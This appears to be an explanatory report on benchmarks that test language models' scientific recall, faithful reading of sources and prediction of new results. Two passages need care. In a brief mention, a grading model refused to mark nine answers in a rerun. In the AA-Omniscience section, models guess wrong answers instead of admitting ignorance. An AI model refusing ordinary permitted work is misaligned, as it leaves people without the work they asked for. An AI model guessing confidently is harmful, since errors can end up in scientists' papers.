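# Testing whether language models can do scientific work: recalling findings, reading sources faithfully and predicting new results

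## The three capabilities and what distinguishes them

Language models are computer programs that take in and produce text. Scientists use them to look up past findings, summarise papers and predict how experiments will turn out. A model may do well at one task and badly at another, so researchers test each one with a different kind of question. The questions differ in what the model receives and what it has to supply.

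*Retrospective recall*, or recall for short, means answering a question about a published finding from what the model learned in training, with no source provided. *Comprehension fidelity*, or faithful reading, means reporting what a provided source says, with the same scope and certainty as the source. *Prospective extrapolation*, or prediction, means stating a study's result from a description of the study, usually its background and methods, when the model has neither seen the result in training nor been given it.

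### Training, cutoffs and benchmarks

Recall and prediction both depend on training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in stages. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, they run this text through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections called weights. For weeks or months, the network guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of guesses, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. In post-training, developers use chosen examples and rewards for good answers to make the network respond usefully to questions.

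Whatever a model retains of an article is mixed with everything else in its weights, not filed in a database. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, suspect that a typical scientific article, which probably occurs only once in the training data, leaves behind general patterns but no stored text. Models can, however, memorise a passage that recurs many times, such as the Gettysburg Address.

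A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the developer's page for a model released on 1 September 2026, lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both dates are in June 2026 for this model. They can differ for other models because people keep writing about a discovery long after it happens, so the last months before a training cutoff are thinly covered.

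Declared knowledge cutoffs are rough. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used time-sensitive factual questions to estimate when models' knowledge ends. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it estimated September 2023, although OpenAI had declared July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Tests of prediction are affected more when a model's knowledge extends past the declared cutoff, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that it may do so by a few months. The release date is the safe limit because a released model's weights normally stay fixed.

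The tests are called benchmarks. The word comes from land surveying, where a physical mark served as the reference point for measuring elevations (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). In AI, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

### One paper, three questions

Suppose a laboratory grows 240 tomato seedlings of one variety in a greenhouse. The researchers add a soil fungus to half of the pots. They water some plants with moderately salty water and others with very salty water, then weigh the roots after six weeks. The treated plants have roots 18% heavier than the untreated ones at moderate salt, but there is no detectable difference at high salt. The paper, invented for this example, appears in March 2026 and concludes that the fungus may help this variety in moderately salty soil.

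| Capability | What the model receives | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The question alone | What did the 2026 greenhouse study find about the fungus and root weight at high salt? | No detectable difference |
| Faithful reading | The full paper | What does the paper conclude about the fungus as a protection against salt? | It may help one tomato variety in moderately salty soil |
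| Prediction | Background and methods, with the results removed | Will treated seedlings have heavier roots than untreated ones at moderate salt? At high salt? | Yes at moderate salt, no at high salt |

A marker would check the answer to the reading question against the paper, whether or not the paper is right. "The fungus protects crops from salt" is a bad answer even if later work shows it to be true, because the study tested only one variety and the paper's conclusion was hedged. The correct reading stays the same even if the laboratory's scales turn out to have been faulty. The prediction is checked against what the researchers measured, so a botanist with excellent reasons can still get it wrong.

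Whether a question tests prediction depends on the model and on what that model can look up. For a model with a training cutoff of December 2025, the prediction question works as intended because the paper did not exist yet. The developer's next model has training data running to September 2026, which may include the paper, so the same question may test recall instead. If the model is given the paper or finds it on the web, the question tests reading.

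Prediction tests can lose questions quickly as models with later cutoffs come out. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast the effects of economic programmes from preregistrations, which are study plans that researchers file publicly. GPT-5.5 could be tested on papers in the sample that first appeared in January 2026 or later, which gave 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra has a later cutoff, so it could be tested only on papers from May onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Within months of coming out, the other 15 papers could no longer be used to test the newer model's predictions.

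When a paper predates a model's cutoff, recall is possible but not guaranteed. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models the same kinds of questions about advances before and after their cutoffs and found only modest differences in performance. For example, GPT-5.4 picked the technical approach behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time for advances after its cutoff, and about four percentage points more often for earlier ones. Evidently the model was not just recalling answers for the older advances. But when recall is possible, a correct answer doesn't show that the model made a prediction, so the tester has to rule out recall some other way.

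Prediction also involves recall. A good guess about the tomatoes would draw on earlier studies of the fungus, salt stress and tomato roots. The definitions distinguish questions by the information available to the test-taker, so a model may answer all three kinds in much the same way.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking benchmarks

Luo and colleagues drew an older and coarser division. They built BrainBench, a test in which people and models try to pick a neuroscience study's real abstract over an altered one. They call most scientific benchmarks backward-looking because the questions are about accepted facts, and they give the example of a student recalling a fact about the Gettysburg Address from a history class. A forward-looking benchmark is about results that are new to the test-taker. Their example is a table tennis fan predicting who will win the next set, based on knowledge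 of the players and the match so far.

The fan can be wrong because of ignorance, perhaps of a player's sore wrist, or because of chance, such as a breeze that moves the ball. Luo and colleagues call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. More knowledge reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Even a perfect forecaster will therefore get some sets wrong, so the highest achievable forecasting score is below the 100% that a perfect student could get on the history test.

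This scheme counts summarising a paper and citing it accurately as backward-looking, alongside recalling facts. Luo and colleagues use the grouping to suggest that the tendency behind hallucination, the production of false statements that sound right, is also useful. A model that blends many noisy studies may garble the details of any one of them and still predict the next one's results well. That is plausible, but BrainBench measures only the forecasting. Showing that the same blending causes both the garbling and the good forecasts would require measuring the two together in the same models.

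Separating recall from faithful reading is still useful in practice because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. A model that fails a recall question may lack the fact, and giving it the paper can fix that. The same fix won't work when a model turns "may help one tomato variety" into "protects crops", because it already has the paper.

### How strong a test of prediction can be

A test of prediction is reliable only to the extent that researchers can be sure the model could not have seen the answer. They have three ways to make sure of this, and the easiest is the least reliable.

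Most existing tests use published results dated after the training cutoff. The BrainBench abstracts date from 2023, and the collection that Wu and colleagues assembled covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Vivalt's economics questions also use such results. Because the answers are already in print, a team can write thousands of questions at once. But these tests rely on publication dates, and a journal article may follow a preprint or a conference talk by many months. The cutoff is also blurry. Vivalt therefore searched for the earliest public trace of each result and dropped papers whose findings had become public too early. The models could also flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the papers Vivalt kept but some in the papers it dropped, which is decent evidence that the search caught some results the models already knew.

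*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used a stricter variant, in which models forecast results reported in new AI papers immediately after release, before outside search engines had indexed them. On 79 such results, GPT-5 with web search had an average error of 14.1, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average.

We can be more confident that a model hasn't seen an experiment's results when the experiment is complete but unpublished. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used a 2021 experiment in which 7,665 people from 23 countries rated men and women who reacted to trouble at work, some with anger and some without. The team already had the 24 effect sizes but had not published them when it asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast them, so the test did not depend on a training cutoff.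 The training data may still have included related findings. One of the 27 versions of the experiment directly repeated an earlier published study, and the other 26 tested the same idea in other ways. But the backlash against angry women reported in the earlier study did not reliably reappear, so repeating its conclusion would not have been enough to predict the new results.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both sorts of material in a benchmark where a model ranks a set of experiments by an outcome such as the yield of a chemical reaction. It has 100 public tasks built from 85 papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and 16 private tasks built from unpublished laboratory work. One of the models tested, Claude Fable 5.1, has a June 2026 cutoff, near the end of that period, so many of the public tasks could in principle be recall questions for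 it. Tu and colleagues remove identifying details from the tasks and forbid models to look up the results or reconstruct them from memory. These rules may well restrain a model, but they cannot remove what it has already learned from a paper. The private tasks do not depend on the rules in the same way, but they come from only four series of experiments, which is a narrow base for conclusions about laboratory science.

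The strongest arrangement is to register the forecast before anyone runs the experiment, so that no result can leak and the tester cannot select questions, even unconsciously, by how they came out. Human forecasting offers a precedent for recording predictions early. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for the 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. Results were available for only 66 of the projects, which suggests that testers using this method may have to wait a long time for results.

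For language models, the nearest thing is a live competition on clinical trials, designed to run four times a year and described in *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Entrants submit predictions before a three-month window opens, and the organisers score them only on trials whose results first become public during that window. The organisers can write questions without any results because a trial must name its outcome measures, such as five-year survival, in advance. Predictions for the first live round were due by 31 May 2026. By the deadline, a trial that will report within the next three months has usually treated most of its patients, so many of these forecasts concern results that exist but are not yet public. Clear cases of model forecasts recorded before an experiment begins are hard to find.

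### Predicting results and predicting research

People also use "scientific forecasting" to mean predicting what researchers will work on next. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a survey of attempts to anticipate research, lists work on predicting how a study turns out separately from work on predicting what a community will study. In the tomato example, whether somebody tests the fungus on salt-stressed plants in 2026 depends on grants, fashions and what laboratories have available, not on whether the fungus makes the roots grow.

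*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions about scientific publishing, using 98,000 AI papers. In one task, a model receives the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper and writes that paper's title and abstract. Other tasks concern co-authors, citation counts and the growth of topics. A second language model grades each generated abstract from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, while submitting one of the influential papers at random scored 4.31. The list of influential papers also helps the model a lot, and nobody has that list before the paper is written.

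*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, which tests whether models can predict research ideas. A model reads the recent literature on a machine-learning topic and proposes five ranked ideas, which earn credit if they match papers from roughly the next three months. When each model worked from a one-paragraph summary of the literature, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 94.9% of trials, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. A separate assessment found that the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were broader, and broad ideas match more papers, so Li and colleagues don't attribute all of the lead to better forecasting.

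Some questions test a model's predictions of both what experiments will show and what researchers will publish by a given date. Wu and colleagues asked models whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a certain kind of opioid-receptor drug strengthens pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered no, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. That argument doesn't address the pharmacology. GPT-5.4 answered 49.1% of yes-or-no questions of this type correctly, about the same as chance, but a low score here could come from misjudging the experiments, misjudging what researchers would report in time, or both.

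## Testing recall of published findings

In a recall test, the model cannot look anything up, so each question has to be clear without the paper it came from. "What did the fungus do to root weight?" has one answer for someone reading a particular tomato paper, but many other researchers have grown plants with fungi. The question writer has to add details such as the crop, the salt level and the year until only one answer fits.

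### Writing and marking the questions

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a recall test of 6,000 questions that their benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis, built from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover six domains, one of which is science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions, then revised or removed the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. GPT-5 removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of the document rather than the subject. The firm also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

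Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because a program only has to compare letters. But random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and the options can reveal the answer. Short written answers avoid both problems, but marking them takes some judgement. AA-Omniscience uses another language model to do it. One question requires the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The marking model counts "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

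### From exam papers to Humanity's Last Exam

Older benchmarks mostly took their questions from exams written for people. Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020, with four-option questions in 57 subjects, including school and university sciences. MedMCQA followed in 2022, with more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, so it does little to distinguish between them.

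For GPQA (2023), Rein and colleagues paid specialists to write 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search would not easily answer. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used models to select hard questions. Contributors first put each question to several leading models, and it went on to human reviewers only if the models failed. The benchmark has 2,500 questions across many subjects, most with short written answers. Early scores were very low, with GPT-4o getting 2.7%. By early 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.4% for GPT-5.2 on the questions without images.

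These scores don't measure the share of expert knowledge that a model can recall, because many of the questions also require reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 144 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and removed those that did not require several steps of physical reasoning. Some of the removed questions were pure recall, such as the exponents of particular terms in little-known theories, but 99 questions, more than two thirds, remained. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of practical biology tasks, therefore seems to go too far, at least for physics, in saying that tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam largely capture "rote knowledge". When a model fails one of the 99 questions, it may lack a fact or it may have made a mistake in the derivation, and the score is the same either way. A higher score may likewise come from better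 reasoning with no gain in knowledge.

PubMedQA, from 2019, is partly a reading test, though it often appears in lists of medical knowledge tests. Its questions come largely from the titles of biomedical papers, and the model answers yes, no or maybe. In the usual setup, the model also gets the paper's abstract with the conclusion removed, so it has to work out what the reported results imply. Laurent and colleagues accordingly list it among tests of finding and extracting published information.

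### When the answer key is wrong

Every score depends on which answers the testers treat as correct. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for biology, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

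If all of those keys are wrong, a chemist who knows every right answer will score only about 71%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys. In practice, the chemist would probably score somewhat above 71%, since an expert might still choose an answer that FutureHouse considered misleading rather than wrong.

The estimate also depends on how many experts have to object. In Phan and colleagues' own review, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall. On biology, chemistry and health questions the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one reviewer's objection was enough. In the physics review, a similar share of the remaining questions, 16 of 99, had an incorrect or unphysical answer in the key.

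One reason for so many errors is that the reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Another is the rule that a question is kept only if the models fail it. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and the models correctly answer 800 of the other 950. The rule removes those 800 but keeps all 50 flawed questions, because the models' answers don't match the key. The share of questions with a wrong key rises from 5% to 25% (50 of the remaining 200).

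Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. One corrected question concerned speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target model accepts the proposals if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is the theoretical rate.

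Some of the corrections affected only the worked solutions, which don't count towards the score. On questions where the wording or the answer key changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Over all the text-only questions, the seven models with full results in the paper gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. Part of the gain may come from how the corrections were made. Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by leading models to help judge which answer keys were correct, which could bias the corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

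*BioEVAL* (2026), which presents 380 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, used models only to choose which questions experts should review again. It tested 21 models and sent back the 20 questions that the fewest had answered correctly. A question that nearly every model misses may be hard or may have a wrong answer key, and it takes an expert to tell which.

### Accuracy and guessing

Even with a perfect answer key, accuracy doesn't distinguish models that give wrong answers from models that respond "I don't know". Most benchmarks give no marks for either response, so guessing can only raise a model's score. But a wrong answer is worse for a scientist using the model, because it may end up in a paper.

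AA-Omniscience therefore tells the models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and measures how often they guess anyway. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 295 wrong and declines to answer the other 205, its hallucination rate is 295 ÷ (295 + 205), or 59%. The share of its answers that are wrong is lower, at 37% (295 of 795). Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator.

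The test's overall score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The table compares the model above with two other invented models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses often | 500 | 295 | 205 | 50% | 59% | 20.5 |
| Guesses seldom | 500 | 50 | 450 | 50% | 10% | 45 |
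| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A model that never answered would get an index score of zero, which used to be respectable. It would have come fourth out of 36 when Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, 4.8, because it was nearly as accurate and guessed less.

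Accuracy has risen quickly since then. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. By early September, it listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate, at 67%, with an index of 43, just behind GPT-6 Astra's leading 44. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and index imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

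Other leading models guess much less. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rate as in the example, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, though. The lowest in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights.

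These figures pool all six domains, and a model's overall rank can be a poor guide to how well it does in science. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 had the best index in the science, engineering and mathematics domain, although Claude 4.1 Opus led overall. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came seventh in that domain but sixteenth overall.

### Which papers models recall

An average score also hides the difference between famous and obscure work. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

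A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier with real records. It gave each reference a match score, which rose with matching details and fell with contradictory ones. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Smith and colleagues multiplied the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the other authors tested it against human reviewers without using Smith's ratings. The program agreed with the reviewers 94.4% of the time and never accepted an invented reference as real.

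Larger models did better, and so did models writing about heavily studied topics. For 16 open models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in the model, in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the middle of the curve, the score rises by about 0.35 when the model is ten times larger and by about 0.11 when the topic has ten times as many works. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since models of the same size sometimes had quite different scores. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average score, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

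Smith and colleagues also counted citations to the papers that models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so the larger model also recalled less cited papers. The smallest models could hardly do the task. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

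This is good evidence about references, but a model may be able to state a finding without being able to name who published it. The test also left the choice of papers to the models, which favours famous ones. Smith and colleagues could not see the training data, so they used the number of works on a topic as a proxy for how often it appeared there.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to recall a paper's title and first author more accurately the more it has been cited, but that citations make almost no difference for the year. The correlation between citation count and accuracy was 0.60 for the title, 0.50 for the first author and 0.04 for the year, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model that names a well-known paper correctly may therefore still misdate it.

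The effect of a paper's age is harder to study because a model cannot recall papers that came out after its training cutoff. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested models that wrote citation records with the help of web search. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, 82.0% for rarely cited papers from 2015 to 2025, and 65.0% for papers from after the cutoff, for which they had to rely on search.

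## Testing whether a model can find and read a source

A model that doesn't recall a paper can still answer a question about it by finding and reading the paper. If the answer is wrong, the model may have failed to find the paper, looked in the wrong part of it or misread the right part. LABBench2, the biology benchmark from Laurent and colleagues, makes these failures easier to tell apart because it gives models different amounts of help with questions about the same figures and tables.

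Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI tools for research, released LABBench2 in February 2026 as the successor to the 2024 benchmark LAB-Bench. LABBench2 has about 1,900 tasks, roughly two thirds of them about papers, patents or clinical trial records. The rest cover other parts of a biologist's work, such as fixing faulty laboratory protocols and designing DNA sequences.

### Questions with only one source

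Edison hired people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related field to write most of the literature questions. Each answer had to come from a single source, and no other source could contradict it. For questions about figures, the answer also could not appear in the text of the same paper.

Suppose the invented tomato paper has a graph of the average number of leaves each week, but the text mentions only the final count. "In which week did the treated plants first have more leaves?" would be a good figure question. A question about root weight would not, because the text gives the answer. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from the paper on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures. Many researchers thought a component called invariant point attention was the key to its success. One figure shows that removing the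 component made only a modest difference, but the text doesn't mention this.

Hired experts and Edison's own staff reviewed and revised each question over several rounds. They checked that the answer was correct and appeared only in the source. If the model had to find the source paper itself, the question also needed enough detail to identify the paper, as a recall question does.

Reviewers can't search everything ever written, so some answers may be available elsewhere. They also can't tell by reading a question whether a model has already memorised the paper.

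### Image, whole paper or nothing

LABBench2 contains 101 figure questions and 100 table questions, each in three versions. In the first, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the second, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to locate the right figure or table. In the third, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

Errors in the image version are mostly failures to read or reason about the image. If the model makes more errors with the PDF, the extra ones are probably failures to locate the figure, and any further errors in the third version are failures to find the paper. The table shows the best scores on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard.

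| What the model receives | Best score on figures | Best score on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Whole PDF | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Nothing | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 has the best figure score in all three rows. It answered 67 of the 101 questions correctly when given the image, 65 when given the PDF and 43 when given neither. It missed 34 questions even with the image. It missed two more when it had to locate the figure in the PDF, a difference that could be chance, and another 22 when it also had to find the paper.

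Laurent and colleagues say that the largest drops come from having to find the right source and then locate the right part of it. GPT-5.2's figure scores dropped a lot when it had to find the source, but not when it only had to locate the figure within it. Locating the right part seems to matter more for tables, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% from the image but at most 85% from the PDF. GPT-5.2 Pro scored at most 82% from the PDF and 70% when it also had to find the paper.

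To find the paper, the model has to identify it and also get a version that includes the figure, but a web search may return only text. The difficulty of getting the figure probably explains part of the drop, because the same generation of models is good at finding documents. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.3% on questions that required finding a particular clinical trial and 90.9% on similar questions about patents. White and colleagues warn that results like these can depend more on how robust a model's search tools are than on how well it reasons.

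One remedy is to give every system the same search tools and collection of papers, as the research institute Ai2 does in *AstaBench*. Another is to score the search separately. Ai2 has a version of LAB-Bench's literature questions in which systems get credit for ranking the right papers highly, whether or not they can answer the question.

### How much tools help

The tools in LABBench2 are mainly web search and code execution. A model needs them to find a paper published after its training cutoff, but they can also help when it already has the paper. Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* lists five models' scores on the table questions with the PDF supplied.

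| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 85% |

Three of the models gained seven to ten points with tools, and the other two hardly changed. The runs with tools also used a high reasoning-effort setting, which lets a model work on a question for longer, so the gains may not come from the tools alone. The same is true of the gain on figure images, where GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% without tools and its leading 66.3% evidently comes from the run with tools and high effort.

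Models have become much better at reading images since LAB-Bench came out. FutureHouse found then that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near chance on the figure questions, although people did well. More recently, the data company Mercor reported that GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on a public set of questions about charts from scientific preprints, but 82.7% on Mercor's extended version. The new questions may be harder, or seeing the public ones in training may have helped the model.

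### Full texts, supplementary files and excluded studies

LitQA3 has 168 questions about the text of research papers. For each question, the model has to find one particular paper and read beyond the abstract. Most of the questions are new, and the others are LAB-Bench questions reworded to work without answer options. GPT-5.2 Pro has the best score, 85.1%.

GPT-5.2 scored 81.5% on LitQA3 with tools. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, lists a June 2026 rerun of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark in which the same model scored 79.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the written answers in the rerun but refused to mark nine of them, which didn't count towards the score. The two results are close enough to suggest that the original one was not due to chance.

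Models do far worse on supplementary material, the extra files in which researchers put detailed methods, additional results and raw data. GPT-5.2 Pro has the best score on SuppQA2, a set of 125 questions about these files, but that score is only 36.8%, less than half its score on LitQA3. Laurent and colleagues suspect that models struggle largely because the files come in different types, such as PDFs, spreadsheets and images. But SuppQA2 has no version that gives the model the files, so a tester can't tell whether a model failed to get the right file or failed to read it.

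The source-quality questions are about whether a study is suitable evidence. They come from 100 systematic reviews in medicine. In a systematic review, experts search for all the studies on a question, decide which are good and relevant enough to use, and record why they excluded the others. A review of whether a drug prevents migraines in adults might exclude a trial because all its patients were children.

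Each of the 150 questions identifies an excluded study, states the review's research question and asks why the experts excluded the study. The model gets no checklist of common faults. Laurent and colleagues checked that a specialist could work out the answer from the research question and the study's design.

Gemini 3 Pro has the best score, an impressive 90%. However, the model is told from the start that the experts rejected the study and only has to explain why, so a model that found fault with every study could still do well. The reviews also list the studies that the experts accepted. A test that mixed accepted and rejected studies and asked which to exclude would show more about a model's judgement.

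### Why scores fell from LAB-Bench to LABBench2

Laurent and colleagues compared models on the task types that appear in both benchmarks. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the task.

LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions, whereas LABBench2 mostly requires written answers. Models may have relied on the options in LAB-Bench, which could partly explain the difference in scores, but the questions also changed. Experts wrote new questions about figures and tables, chose longer and more complex laboratory protocols, and asked for more obscure information from biological databases.

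LAB-Bench also supplied an image of each figure, while the standard version of LABBench2's figure questions supplies nothing. Receiving the image rather than nothing changes GPT-5.2's score by about 24 points, nearly as much as the smallest fall between the benchmarks. Even the image version can't be compared cleanly with LAB-Bench, because it has new questions as well as a new format. Measuring the effect of the format would require asking the same questions with the same materials, once with answer options and once without.

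Newer models have recovered much of the drop in scores. The best average on Edison's leaderboard is 60.9%, for GPT-5.2 with tools, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports 82.1% for a more recent model. The two averages may not cover the same tasks and settings. The newest models may also have seen some of the questions in training, because Edison put them online in February 2026 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the more recent model a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. Models with web search might also find the questions online.

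### Checking that the model used the source

A model can answer a question correctly without reading the source, because it may have learned the answer in training. The simplest check is to ask the same question without a source or search tools. White and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 this way to see how much they could guess. Without tools, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% on LABBench2's database questions and 5.8% in a rerun, so it could answer few of them from memory or by guessing.

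When a model does well without the source, the check leaves some doubt about how many of its answers came from reading. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right with no source and 80 right with the paper. At least 50 of those 80 answers depended on having the paper. For the other 30, the model may have read the paper or repeated what it already knew.

A tester can resolve those cases by altering the source so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. The tomato paper found no detectable difference in root weight at high salt. The tester could change that result to a 25% increase and ask what the paper reports. A model that answers "a 25% increase" has read the altered paper, while one that answers "no detectable difference" is relying on memory.

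Testing a model with an altered passage works only if the model remembers the original finding. *FIDES* (2026), which tests a method for making models follow the text they are given, therefore selects questions that models can already answer confidently from two general-knowledge collections. Each set has 8,000 questions. Because the tester supplies the passage and changes only its meaning, a wrong answer can't be due to a failed search. *FIDES* also includes 8,000 questions with unaltered passages, to check that the method still works when the text agrees with the model's memory.

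*TokenMem* (2026) applies the same idea to science and medicine. It takes multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, which covers school science, and MedQA, which covers medical exams. For each question, a language model writes an encyclopedia-style passage of 150 to 200 words that supports a wrong answer. The passage keeps the structure and style of a correct one and changes only the key facts. This produced 2,745 science passages and 1,146 medical passages.

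*TokenMem* compares its own method of supplying knowledge with ordinary retrieval, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one example, the model ignores the passage and answers from memory under ordinary retrieval, but follows the passage under the new method. In another, the model using the new method points out that the passage conflicts with its prior knowledge, but still gives the passage's answer. That answer is correct in a reading test, and a scientist would also want to know about the conflict. In a third example, the model ignores the passage under both methods.

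These passages are much shorter and simpler than a research paper. A paper may state its main finding in the abstract, the results, a table, a figure and the discussion, and a tester would have to change it everywhere. If one mention of the original finding remained, a model could get the "remembered" answer by reading the paper carefully. *LastingBench* (2025) deals with longer texts by locating the passages a model needs to answer a question and rewriting them to contradict what the model remembers.

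LABBench2 also uses altered documents, but a good score on them doesn't show that the model relied on the document in front of it. For 125 questions, experts put an error into a laboratory protocol, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describe the bad result that would follow. The model has to identify the error. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score, 61.6%. Remembering the original protocol would help the model here, because it could spot the change by comparison.

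Testers can also use invented documents, which the model can't have memorised. A lower score on these suggests that memory was helping with the real documents, but only if the two sets are equally hard. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests that compared invented documents with a different set of real ones, or rewrote passages in ways that moved the evidence or changed the reasoning. It fills each template once with real facts and once with invented ones, so both versions have the same structure and require the same reasoning. When a model gets the invented version wrong, the tester can look at its answer to the matching real question and check whether the model could have recalled that answer directly.

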